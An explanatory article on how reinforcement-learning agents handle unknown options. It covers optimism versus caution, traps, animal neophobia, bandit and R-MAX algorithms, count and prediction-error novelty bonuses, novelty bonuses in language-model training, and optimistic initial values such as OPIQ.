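# Caution and optimism about the unknown in reinforcement-learning exploration

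## What does it mean for a learning agent to be optimistic or cautious?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an environment and receives a number, the *reward*, after each action. It isn't told which actions are right, so it has to learn from experience which ones earn the most reward over the long run. At the start it has tried nothing, so it needs some way to deal with unknown options. It can treat them as opportunities and explore them, or as threats and avoid them. Most methods in the field explore, whereas many animals at first avoid new things.

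A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard or the charge left in a robot's battery. An *action* takes the agent from one state to the next, often partly at random, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states together make up a Markov decision process.

The agent maximises the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a *discount* between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. At a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. It can be much higher or lower than the state's immediate reward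 would suggest, because it also depends on the states that follow.

The agent has to estimate these values from experience, so it faces a conflict between *exploitation*, taking the action that looks best so far, and *exploration*, trying others in case one is better. An agent that only exploits may keep taking the second-best action forever, while constant exploration makes no use of what the agent has learned.

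### An untried corridor

Suppose an agent is in a room where it receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10. A door leads to a corridor the agent has never entered. The corridor may give a reward of 2 per step forever, which is worth 20, or it may give no reward and have no way back, which is worth 0. The agent assigns probability q to the bad case.

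Going in is then worth 20(1 − q) on average. A *risk-neutral* agent, which considers only the average, enters when this exceeds 10, which happens when q is below 0.5. It goes in at q = 0.3, where the corridor is worth 14, but stays at q = 0.6, where the corridor is worth 8. Patience doesn't affect the choice, because a higher discount factor scales up the values of the room and the corridor in the same proportion.

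The threshold of one half lets us define optimism and caution fairly exactly. An optimistic agent enters at some values of q above one half, and a cautious agent refuses at some values below it. A risk-neutral agent that believes q is 0.7 also stays in the room, but it does so by applying the usual expected-value calculation to a pessimistic belief. The two kinds of refusal look the same from outside, which causes a good deal of confusion about "cautious" agents.

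An agent's *prior* is what it believes about its environment before it has any experience of it. Someone who opens a door in an unfamiliar office building expects a room behind it, not a lift shaft, though they have never seen that door open. Experience normally corrects a bad prior, but the corridor is a harsh case because the agent can learn about q only by going in.

### Ignorance and chance

An agent can be unsure for two reasons, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with a coin and a Swahili word in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the environment itself and remains however much the agent learns. Before a coin toss, people can only give probabilities for heads and tails, however much they know about the coin. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more experience can remove it. A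 reader without Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could look it up in a dictionary.

In the corridor, q measures the agent's ignorance, since the corridor's nature is already fixed and a single step inside would reveal it. If the floor instead gave way under a random share q of visitors, q would measure chance. The calculation gives the same result in both cases, so the distinction may not matter to an agent that must make a single choice immediately. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report this as a common Bayesian argument and reply that agents can often postpone a decision or act to learn more. Pausing to look through a window in the door would be worthwhile if the agent is ignorant about the corridor, but not if the floor gives way at random.

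Whether uncertainty comes from irreducible chance or missing information also depends on what the agent can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of object that overlap when a learner measures one feature but separate cleanly when it adds a second, so the uncertainty that looked irreducible came from a missing measurement.

### Rewards the agent gives itself

Infants grasp, bite and throw every new object even though nobody rewards them for it. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) gives this as a clear example of intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for the satisfaction of doing it. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is *intrinsic reward*, which the agent generates itself, unlike the task's reward. The usual kind is an *exploration bonus*, which the agent gets for visiting states or trying actions it has little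 information about.

Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019), in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, imagine a monkey looking for fruit in a dense tree. If it searches at random, it keeps going back along bare branches. If it enjoys new branches for their own sake, it covers more of the tree and comes upon the fruit sooner. They write this as an extra term in the standard equation for value:

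V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) + β N(s) ]

R is the reward for action a in state s, γ is the discount, and E V(s′) is the average value of the next state. The reward and the discounted average value make up the ordinary equation. N(s) is the novelty of the state, and β sets the weight of novelty relative to reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the same idea as task reward plus intrinsic reward times a multiplier that can shrink over time.

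The simplest measure of novelty is a count. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a version in which the bonus for an observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen it before. The bonus shrinks as the observation becomes familiar, from 1 the first time to 1/2 the fourth time and 1/10 the hundredth.

Other bonuses do not fade, because they reward the agent for random outcomes even when it has nothing left to learn from them. An agent rewarded for surprise, in proportion to how improbable an observation was, will forever collect an average of one bit per toss from a coin it already knows to be fair. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* analyses a small environment in which the agent can inspect something informative or keep a random display active. Rewards of this type favour the display, although the agent learns nothing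 about the world from watching it. Even the fading count-based bonus favours the display over a long enough run, because it supplies a wider range of observations. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds that a persistent bonus changes the problem the agent is solving and may leave it with a policy that is wrong for the original task.

A novelty bonus does not depend on q. It adds the same amount to the reward for entering the corridor whether the corridor is good or bad, so it pushes the threshold above one half. The definition of intrinsic reward also allows negative values, so a designer could instead penalize the agent for novelty or for signs of danger.

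### Traps

The bad corridor is a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never again do as well as it could have before. Death is the extreme case, and a crater too steep for a rover to climb out of is a milder one.

Suppose instead that the bad corridor still yields 0 but the agent can walk out after one step. It then loses only one step's reward, so entering a bad corridor is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. On average, entering is worth 20(1 − q) + 9q, which exceeds 10 until q reaches 10/11, about 0.91. Boldness is therefore often just a correct calculation that a mistake would lose little. The same risk-neutral agent, with no bonus of any kind, should try a corridor that is 90 per cent likely to be bad if it can come back, and should refuse one that is 51 per cent likely to be bad if it cannot.

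Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines traps in terms of *regret*, the difference between the reward the agent gets and the reward the best policy for that environment would have got. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step approaches zero. A trap is a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time whatever the agent does next. In Kosoy's example, one action gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in can find out only by choosing an action, so every algorithm fails in at least one of them.

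An untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

The corridor example has the same structure. The agent loses 1 unit of reward per step forever if it enters a bad corridor or stays out of a good one. Staying out lets it enter later, but that option is valuable only if the agent can learn more about the corridor while it waits in the room.

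### Neophobia

Biologists have long studied a cautious response to the unknown called *neophobia*, which means avoiding something, or being slow to approach it, because it is new. *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* describes how a wild rat stretches its neck towards an unfamiliar food, sniffs it, takes a small sample and moves away. If no illness follows, it eats more. Taking a small sample, which the corridor doesn't allow, can limit the harm from a possibly fatal food to a stomach ache.

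Laboratory studies usually measure neophobia, the avoidance of new things, as a delay. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, timed how long 1,439 birds of 136 species took to touch familiar food, with and without a novel object beside it. A bird's neophobia score is the extra time it waited when the object was there. Individual birds were fairly consistent over a couple of weeks, with a repeatability of 0.52 in the novel-object test, where 1 would mean that all the variation was between birds. Waits were about a minute shorter for each additional type of food in a species' diet. Migratory species waited about two minutes longer than resident ones, though the margin of error on that figure runs from a few seconds to over four minutes. Migrants have little time to get to know the places they pass through,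 and the researchers take the result as support for the idea that neophobia rises with danger. Avoiding new things also makes a bird miss new food and new nest sites.

It is less clear whether neophobia is a single trait. In *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025) tested 26 wild-caught house sparrows and found that a bird's wariness of new objects did not predict its wariness of a new cage, even with food in both tests. They acknowledge that such a small sample could miss a weak link. They also point out that an animal that approaches a new thing with no food nearby is showing *neophilia*, attraction to novelty, and that some evidence suggests neophilia and neophobia are distinct traits. If so, a single scale from curious to fearful would poorly describe how sparrows respond to novelty.

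"Cautious" describes behaviour that can have several causes. A bird may hang back from a new object because its prior is that new objects are dangerous, because it gives bad outcomes extra weight, or because it has an inborn aversion to novelty itself. Oudeyer and colleagues call animals' responses to novelty a puzzle, because animals avoid novelty in about as many experiments as they seek it. They discuss two explanations. Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv proposed that animals learn in which kinds of situation new things tend to turn out badly. Decades earlier, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had suggested that the response depends on how novel the thing is, with moderate novelty attracting animals and extreme novelty repelling them.

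Shen et al., in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, observe that studies of novelty in reinforcement learning have concentrated on optimism and information-seeking, and that far fewer computational studies have examined neophobia. They try to cover both in their own model of mice.

### Three questions about danger

People who argue about whether a learning agent needs something like fear tend to confuse three questions: whether it needs fear to state its goal, whether it needs fear to learn that goal without ruin, and whether it needs fear as innate knowledge.

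A *danger term* is a part of the agent's objective or decision rule that responds to expected harm separately from task reward and novelty. The corridor seems to need none, because the trap already leaves the agent 10 worse off than staying. This fits the reward hypothesis, a standard assumption of the field, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. But a designer who wants the agent to refuse at q = 0.3 still has to change something. One option is to score the trap at −20. Going in is then worth 14 − 6 = 8, less than staying, and the agent still maximises one number. Another is to keep the scores but have the agent stop maximising the average. This changes the criterion of optimality, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) treats as one of the two main approaches to safe learning.

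Another approach is to change how the agent explores. Even if a designer sets exactly the right penalty for death, the agent may die while learning what causes it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that optimism relies on later gains making up for early mistakes, which is impossible when a mistake is final. It proposes letting the agent abstain, for a safe reward of 0, whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. But if every situation is far from anything the agent knows, the agent has no safe way to explore and no guarantee of learning to do well.

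Plaut and colleagues identify three known ways to solve the Heaven or Hell problem, which are to assume that every error is recoverable, to give the agent enough prior knowledge, or to let it ask for help. They choose the third and prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent with a mentor can come to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Experiments suggest that the assumption of recoverable errors matters a lot in practice. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a test that makes an environment progressively harder to reverse, every method that learned without resets ended up in the trap, including methods built for safety, while methods that could reset after each attempt kept learning.

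That leaves inborn knowledge, which is whatever evolution or a designer fixes before the agent starts to learn. An agent can't learn from a trap that kills it, so the warning has to come from somewhere else. Kosoy holds that no agent can overcome this problem without prior knowledge, and counts a human adviser as one way to supply it. Inborn knowledge could be a prior, a starting policy or a set of starting values rather than a fear. Designers are usually advised to put know-how there and use the reward only to specify what they want. Suppose an agent starts out believing that dark corridors are traps with probability 0.8, and cares only about task reward. It values a dark corridor at 4 and stays in its room. This agent has inborn caution without a danger term, and it will never collect the 20 from a dark corridor that happens to be safe.

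## Why do most exploration methods assume the unknown is good?

*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* is the rule of acting as if each unknown option were as good as the evidence allows. The main argument for it is that an agent is more likely to correct an overestimate than an underestimate. If the agent overestimates an untried option, it will try it, and either the option turns out to be good or a disappointing reward lowers the estimate and the agent goes elsewhere. If the agent underestimates an option, it avoids it and never gets the experience that would correct the mistake.

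Outside the simplest problems, researchers used optimism about the unknown for years before anyone justified it. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) lists optimistic methods going back to 1990 and notes that a 1996 survey of the field put the idea under the heading "Ad-Hoc Techniques".

### UCB1

The simplest problem has only one state. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, each of which pays between 0 and 1 at random around an average of its own. The gambler has to find the best machine while losing as little as possible on the others. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit*. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that a short rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), does well on it. The gambler plays each machine once, and from then on plays whichever has the highest index:

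index = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

The mean is the machine's average payout so far, n is the number of times the gambler has played it, and t is the total number of plays on all machines. The square root is a generous margin of error, so the machine's true average almost certainly lies below the index. The margin shrinks as the gambler plays the machine. It grows very slowly while the gambler plays others, so the gambler eventually tries even a machine with a poor record again.

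Suppose machine A has averaged 0.6 over 100 plays and machine B has averaged 0.5 over 4 plays, so t = 104. A's index is 0.6 + √(9.29/100), or about 0.90, and B's is 0.5 + √(9.29/4), or about 2.02. The gambler plays B, even though B has the lower average. B's index is above the top payout of 1 because the margin is still so wide after four plays. If B keeps averaging 0.5, the gambler will play it about 54 more times in a row before its index drops below A's.

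The gambler's regret is the expected shortfall compared with always playing the best machine. Each play of an inferior machine increases regret by that machine's gap Δ, the difference between its true average payout and the best machine's. Limiting how often the gambler plays inferior machines is therefore enough to limit regret.

UCB1 picks an inferior machine only when that machine's index is at least as high as the best machine's. For that to happen, at least one of the following must be true:

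- The best machine has been so unlucky that even its index is below its true average.
- The inferior machine has been so lucky that its average exceeds the true one by more than the margin.
- The inferior machine's margin is still more than half the gap.

Luck that extreme accounts for only about four plays, however long the game lasts. The margin falls to half the gap once the gambler has played the machine 8 ln t / Δ² times, and after that only bad luck can make the gambler play it again. With a gap of 0.1, the expected number of plays on the worse of two machines is at most about 11,000 in a million plays, for a regret of about 1,100. A gambler who instead picks at random 5 per cent of the time will play the worse machine 25,000 times through those random picks alone, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the game. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had shown in 1985 that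 no policy can do better than logarithmic growth.

Random exploration without optimism can also achieve logarithmic regret if the exploration rate falls in proportion to 1/t. Auer and colleagues simulated 100,000 plays on each of seven sets of machines, and an optimally tuned random explorer almost always did best. But they had to search for a good setting for each set, and performance usually fell quickly when the setting was wrong. A refined version of UCB1 did about as well in most cases without tuning, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

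### R-MAX

When actions lead from one state to another, the agent may have to plan a route to unknown parts of the environment. The R-MAX algorithm does this with a model that has an entry for every action in every state. An entry counts as unknown until the agent has tried that action in that state a set number of times. Every unknown entry gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives the same reward forever. The agent works out the best policy for this partly imaginary model, follows it, and recalculates whenever an entry becomes known.

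Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that an agent is always either doing well or likely to learn something if its model overestimates the rewards of unknown entries and is accurate about known ones. The return such an agent plans for is at least as high as the best it could get. Its actual return can fall short of the plan only if it reaches an unknown entry, and then it learns. If its average reward per step is α below the optimum, its chance of reaching an unknown entry within the planning period is at least α divided by the maximum reward. With a maximum reward of 2 and a shortfall of 0.1, that chance is at least 5 per cent per planning period. The number of entries is finite, so the agent eventually stops exploring.

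This takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, which can still be very long. With ten states, a ten-step planning period, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires 64 billion tries of each action before its entry counts as known. The proof gives a reason to trust optimism, but it is less useful as a guide to running the algorithm.

In the corridor example from the previous section, staying in the room is worth 10. The highest reward anywhere is 2 per step, so an R-MAX agent that already knows the room values the untried door at 20 and goes in. It does this for every q, because its calculation doesn't include the probability that the corridor is bad. Even at q = 0.99, when the corridor is worth 0.2 on average, the agent enters. Scoring the trap at −20 doesn't change this, because the agent gives any unknown entry the maximum value, however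 bad the worst case is. Once in the trap, it tries every action there, because it also values each one at 20 until it learns otherwise. A UCB1 agent would go in too, because it tries every option once before it calculates anything.

### What the proofs assume

After a bad play, all the slot machines are still there and pay as they did before. The gambler loses only the gap between the best machine's average payout and that of the machine played. R-MAX needs a similar assumption, which Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge. In their example, which is much like Kosoy's, one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. They conclude that an agent without prior knowledge can learn to behave well only in states it can visit repeatedly.

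They therefore compare the agent with what the best policy can guarantee from the worst starting state, and expect their results to be of interest mainly where every state is reachable from every other, so that mistakes are recoverable. If the corridor is bad, the worst starting state is the trap itself. Every policy earns 0 there, so an agent stuck in it forever still meets the standard. The theorem holds in this case, but it isn't a reason to go through the door.

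The assumption holds for a video game that restarts after each loss, and much of the research on exploration has used games.

### Counts and pseudo-counts

R-MAX treats everything unknown alike until it suddenly becomes known, whereas the count bonus from the previous section changes gradually. The bonus is usually β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state and β sets the strength. As in UCB1, the square root is there because the error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) traces the large-scale versions of the bonus to a 2008 algorithm by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman.

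Because the bonus is part of the reward, it also raises the value of the states leading to it, and the agent can weigh it against its beliefs. If the agent counts the whole corridor as one state and β is 1, the fading bonuses add about 4.5 to the corridor's value, and the agent enters when q is below about 0.72. This makes it bolder than a risk-neutral agent, whose threshold is 0.5, but much less bold than R-MAX.

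One weakness is that the agent gets no bonus for an action until it has taken it. As Rashid and colleagues point out, the value the agent assigns to an untried action then depends on its initial estimate, which is usually near zero with neural networks.

Counting also fails when the agent observes camera or screen images, because almost every image is slightly different and has a count of zero. One remedy is to use hashing to give similar images the same code, then count the codes. Another is the *pseudo-count*, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016. The agent trains a model to assign each image a probability, then compares that probability before and after the model learns from the image once more. As Jaegle and colleagues explain, the size of the change indicates how new the image was.

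The arithmetic follows from ordinary counting. If the agent had seen an image N times in a total of M, its probability would be p = N/M before another viewing and p′ = (N + 1)/(M + 1) after it. Solving for N gives

N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

A rise from 0.01 to 0.0198 corresponds to one earlier viewing, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.0101 corresponds to about 99. The agent uses this N in the count bonus even though it has never seen the exact same image twice.

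### Prediction errors

The agent can also measure novelty by its prediction errors instead of counts. In prediction-error curiosity, it predicts what it will observe next, and its bonus is the size of the error. The version that Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017 compares learned summaries of the images instead of raw pixels. These summaries focus on the parts of the scene that the agent can control. The bonus disappears as situations become familiar and predictable, but it can persist for unpredictable noise.

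*Random network distillation*, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives the agent something else to predict. The designer sets up a neural network with random weights and never trains it. This target network turns each state into a list of numbers, which have no meaning but are always the same for the same state. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce them for the states the agent visits:

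bonus(s) = ‖ predictor(s) − target(s) ‖²

The predictor's error is small in familiar states, which it has been trained on, and large in states unlike any the agent has visited. The method needs no knowledge of the task, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives this as a reason for using it as a baseline.

Methods that use prediction error as an exploration bonus are still optimistic about the unknown, but the proofs for count-based bonuses don't carry over to them. A count bonus shrinks at a known rate, while prediction error shrinks at a rate that depends on how a neural network learns and generalises. If the network predicts well on a state the agent has never visited, the bonus there is small and the agent may not explore it.

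### Dopamine as a bonus

Neuroscientists have found something like a novelty bonus in the brain. In the standard model, dopamine cells signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted:

δ = r + v(next) − v(now)

Here r is the reward and v is the predicted future reward. The model does not easily explain why many of these cells also respond to new sights and sounds that predict no reward. In one recording, a cell in a cat's midbrain responded to a new tone with a burst of activity and then a dip below its normal rate, and it kept doing so over many repetitions.

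Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, suggest that dopamine cells signal a bonus on top of the reward. In one version, they add a novelty term to r that shrinks as the stimulus becomes familiar. They warn that this distorts behaviour if the term fades too slowly. In the other version, the animal gains a bonus on entering a novel state and loses it on leaving, so the total is zero and the best policy stays the same. This second bonus produces a dip on the first trial, whereas the simple novelty term produces one only after some learning. The cat recording doesn't show the early trials clearly enough to decide between them.

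Both versions explain why an animal would approach something new, but not why it might avoid it (neophobia). Kakade and Dayan describe the role of dopamine in punishment as the main remaining conflict between the model and the data.

### Novelty bonuses in language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried exploration bonuses in training language models. A model writes several solutions to a math or programming problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct ones more likely. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in this kind of training comes mainly from randomness in the model's word choices. That randomness tends to collapse early in training, and the model settles on a few ways of solving problems. A wrong solution does no lasting harm by itself, so optimism should be safe here.

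Deciding what counts as a new solution is harder. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried hashing solutions into cells and counting them, but most landed in the same few cells regardless of their reasoning. *Count Counts* (2025) instead trains a network to estimate the counts, and *ExTra* (2026) measures the distance between numerical summaries of the solutions.

Dai and colleagues base their exploration bonuses on the model's own uncertainty. One bonus is larger when the model assigned its own solution a lower probability. The other measures disagreement among several estimates of how well the solution is going, and they prove that in a simplified setting this approximates a count bonus. They cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward so that a strange wrong answer can never score better than a right one. The bonuses raised scores on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics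 contest, by about 3 points.

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) give each solution a bonus hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where h is a list of numbers from inside the model and the matrix Σ summarises the other solutions it is compared with. If solutions fell into separate categories, the bonus for a category seen n times would be roughly 1/n, the square of the usual count bonus. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeded. Ordinary training improved the results for small k but made them worse than before training for large k. With the bonus, the model did as well on AIME 2024 with 80 attempts per problem as it did with 256 after ordinary training, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the contest has only 30 questions. In a separate test that used the same measure to choose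 among finished solutions, the weakest models gained nothing or got worse.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, later applied random network distillation to the internal states of language models. When they gave an exploration bonus for every answer, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage". They then gave the bonus only for correct answers. Each run had 300 training steps, with 16 attempts at each of 4 problems per step, and the bonus had a weight of 0.5. The table gives average results on five mathematics tests for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. DAPO is a standard training algorithm.

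| Training | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.42 | 73.82 |
| DAPO | 45.63 | 74.64 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.08 | 74.43 |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.28 | 76.24 |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.93 | 77.83 |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.81 | 83.04 |

Adding the bonus directly made the model slightly worse at mathematics than DAPO alone. It also left the model below its starting level on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. These drops were modest, but the reward covered only mathematics, so training could not detect or repair the changes that individually recoverable wrong answers had made to the model.

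Punjwani and Goldblum avoided this by training a separate copy of the model as an explorer. They kept the shortest correct solution it found to each problem, up to 500 in all, and trained a second copy first on those solutions and then for correctness alone. They could then discard the explorer, however the bonus had changed it. Novelty does not account for all of the final score of 51.81, since repeating the procedure with several explorers added almost 3 points over a single round.

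It is unclear why a direct bonus helped Tuyls and colleagues but not Punjwani and Goldblum. The two groups used different models and bonuses, and DAPO already includes a change that lets unlikely words gain probability faster, so a bonus may have had less to add.

The same measure of novelty can also serve as a penalty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider a language model that writes many answers to a question and a second network that picks the answer it scores highest. With more answers, it is more likely that a strange one gets a high score by accident. The system doesn't learn from its choice, so a bad pick brings no information to make up for it, and the argument for optimism fails. Yu and colleagues train a predictor on typical answers and subtract its error from the score. On a set of school mathematics problems with 512 answers each, this raised accuracy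 from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent. Ignoring the score and choosing the most typical answer gave 80.3 per cent.

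## What happens when untried actions start with high or low values?

An agent that gets a count bonus only after taking an action needs some other reason to take it the first time. Many agents estimate the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. This estimate, written Q(s, a), needs a starting value before the agent has any experience. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so the starting value can determine whether the agent ever tries an action.

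Rashid and colleagues illustrate the problem with low starting values using one state and two actions. Going left always gives a reward of 0.1, and going right always gives 1. The agent starts with both estimates at zero and breaks the tie at random. If it happens to go left, that estimate rises above zero while the estimate for right stays at zero, so it goes left forever. This happens half the time, and the agent then receives 0.9 less reward per step than it would by going right. A count bonus only widens the gap between the two estimates.

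If both estimates start at 2, the first try lowers one of them, so the agent switches to the other action. It soon settles on going right. Any starting value above 0.1 works here, even if it doesn't exceed the best payoff, because the agent only needs to find that going left pays less than its estimate for going right.

But starting too high slows learning. *RandomizedQ*, a method for small problems, starts its estimates at twice the highest possible return because its proof requires the extra margin. *ReversedQ* (2026) reports that starting at the highest possible return instead makes learning much faster.

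### Zero can be high or low

A neural network's initial estimates of return are usually about zero. This is the lowest possible return if rewards are never negative, so the agent starts out pessimistic, but the highest possible return if rewards are never positive, in which case the agent starts out optimistic.

A designer can turn one case into the other by adding a constant b to every reward. This adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, where γ is the discount. The best policy therefore stays the same as long as the agent can't end the episode early. The table shows the effect on the corridor example with γ = 0.9.

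| Added to every reward | Value of the room | Value of a good corridor | Value of a bad corridor | What a starting value of 0 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 20 | 30 | 10 | Worse than the bad corridor |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | Equal to the bad corridor |
| −2 | −10 | 0 | −20 | Equal to the good corridor |

A greedy agent's apparent caution can be an accident of the reward scale. Suppose the agent knows the room and gives the corridor an initial value of zero. With the original rewards, it never enters the corridor. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes it go in, although the task is the same. Neither decision uses q, the probability that the corridor is bad, so the agent stays out in the first case even if the corridor is almost certainly good, and goes in in the second even if it is almost certainly a trap.

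*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses this effect deliberately. In a grid maze with a reward only at the goal, subtracting a constant from every reward worked better than a count bonus. In the same paper, random network distillation, the prediction-error bonus from the previous section, made a Q-learning network explore worse than it did with no bonus. The bonus is positive everywhere at first, so it acts like a constant added to every reward and makes the starting values pessimistic. Shifting the bonus below zero made it helpful.

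Subtraction worked less well for Rashid and colleagues, whose agent never found the goal on a chain of 100 states when they subtracted 0.1, 1 or 10.

### Why high starting values fade in neural networks

A table of values has a separate entry for each action in each state, so an action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it. A neural network uses the same weights for every state and action, so learning about one action changes the estimates for others, including untried ones.

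Rashid and colleagues set ten small networks to output about 3 everywhere and trained them on a few data points. Away from those points, the trained networks' outputs differed widely from one another, and many were no longer near 3. An untried action can lose its high value in the same way, before the agent has learned anything about it.

Subtracting a constant from the rewards has the same weakness. It works if the network lowers its estimates for familiar actions and leaves those for untried actions near zero, which depends on how it generalises. This may explain why the two groups got different results. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the constant.

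### OPIQ

Rashid and colleagues' solution is to keep the optimism outside the network. Their algorithm, *Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning* (OPIQ), lets the network start low and adds a term that depends only on a count:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

N is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. C sets the size of the optimism and M sets how fast it fades. With M = 2, the term falls from C to C/4 after one try and to C/100 after nine. With M = 0.5, it is still about a third of C after nine tries.

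In the two-action example with C = 1 and M = 2, both actions start at Q⁺ = 1. If the agent goes left first, Q rises to 0.1 but Q⁺ falls to 0.35. It then goes right, which raises that action's Q⁺ to 1.25, and keeps going right as this value falls towards 1.

At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the action with the highest Q⁺ in the current state.
2. It observes the reward and the next state, and adds one to the count for that action.
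3. It calculates a target from the reward, an ordinary count bonus and the highest Q⁺ in the next state.
4. It moves Q for the action it took towards that target.

The third step is *bootstrapping*, in which an agent uses its own estimate of the next state's value instead of waiting to see the full return. Because the target uses Q⁺, the high value of an untried door also raises the value of the room before it, and then of the hallway that leads to the room. The agent therefore has a reason to go back to places where it has left something untried.

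For small problems with a table of estimates, Rashid and colleagues prove that when M is at least 1, regret over T steps grows at most in proportion to √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the number of steps quadruples, this limit only about doubles, while the regret of the greedy agent that gets stuck on the left action quadruples.

The ordinary count bonus is still necessary when rewards are random. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 some of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always gives a small reward. If the optimism fades too fast, a few unlucky zeros can make the agent permanently abandon the first action.

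The proof also assumes that the agent restarts after each fixed-length episode, so a trap lasts only until the episode ends. In the corridor example, OPIQ with C = 20 goes through the door whatever q is, as R-MAX does.

Rashid and colleagues tested OPIQ on three tasks with rare rewards. One was a 100-state chain, where the agent gets a reward of 0.001 for going left at the near end and 1 for going right at the far end. OPIQ did better than the other methods over 20 runs, while an agent with only a count bonus did not reliably reach the far end.

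In the second task, the agent saw an image of a maze whose only reward was at the goal. Over eight runs, OPIQ found the goal and none of the competing methods did. A version of OPIQ without optimism in bootstrapping also found it, though less reliably. This version differed from the count-bonus agent, which failed, only in using Q⁺ to choose actions. That is good evidence that optimism about the first try was why it succeeded.

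The third task was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare. OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the usual training time, and scored higher than the other methods. Each method had only four runs, and all three sets of results use the best settings found in a search.

OPIQ needs a good way to count similar images. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids counting by using the prediction errors of several networks as the extra term. With enough networks and a large enough weight on the term, untried actions start with optimistic values with high probability.

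### Taking the lower of two estimates

Many widely used algorithms are designed to underestimate values. They train an *actor* network to choose actions and a *critic* network to estimate the value of those actions. The actor learns to choose actions with high estimated values, so it tends to favor actions whose values the critic overestimates.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Three times out of four, the higher estimate is 1, so the action that looks best has an average estimate of 0.5. A common remedy for this overestimation is to train two critics and use the lower estimate for each action. If their errors are independent, the action that looks best then has an average estimate of −0.125.

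The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, when training an actor, underestimating action values is usually less dangerous than overestimating them. Underestimation may slow learning, but overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only look good. The argument for optimism is that acting on an overestimate corrects it, but bootstrapping can spread the overestimate to many other states before the agent gets the experience needed to correct it.

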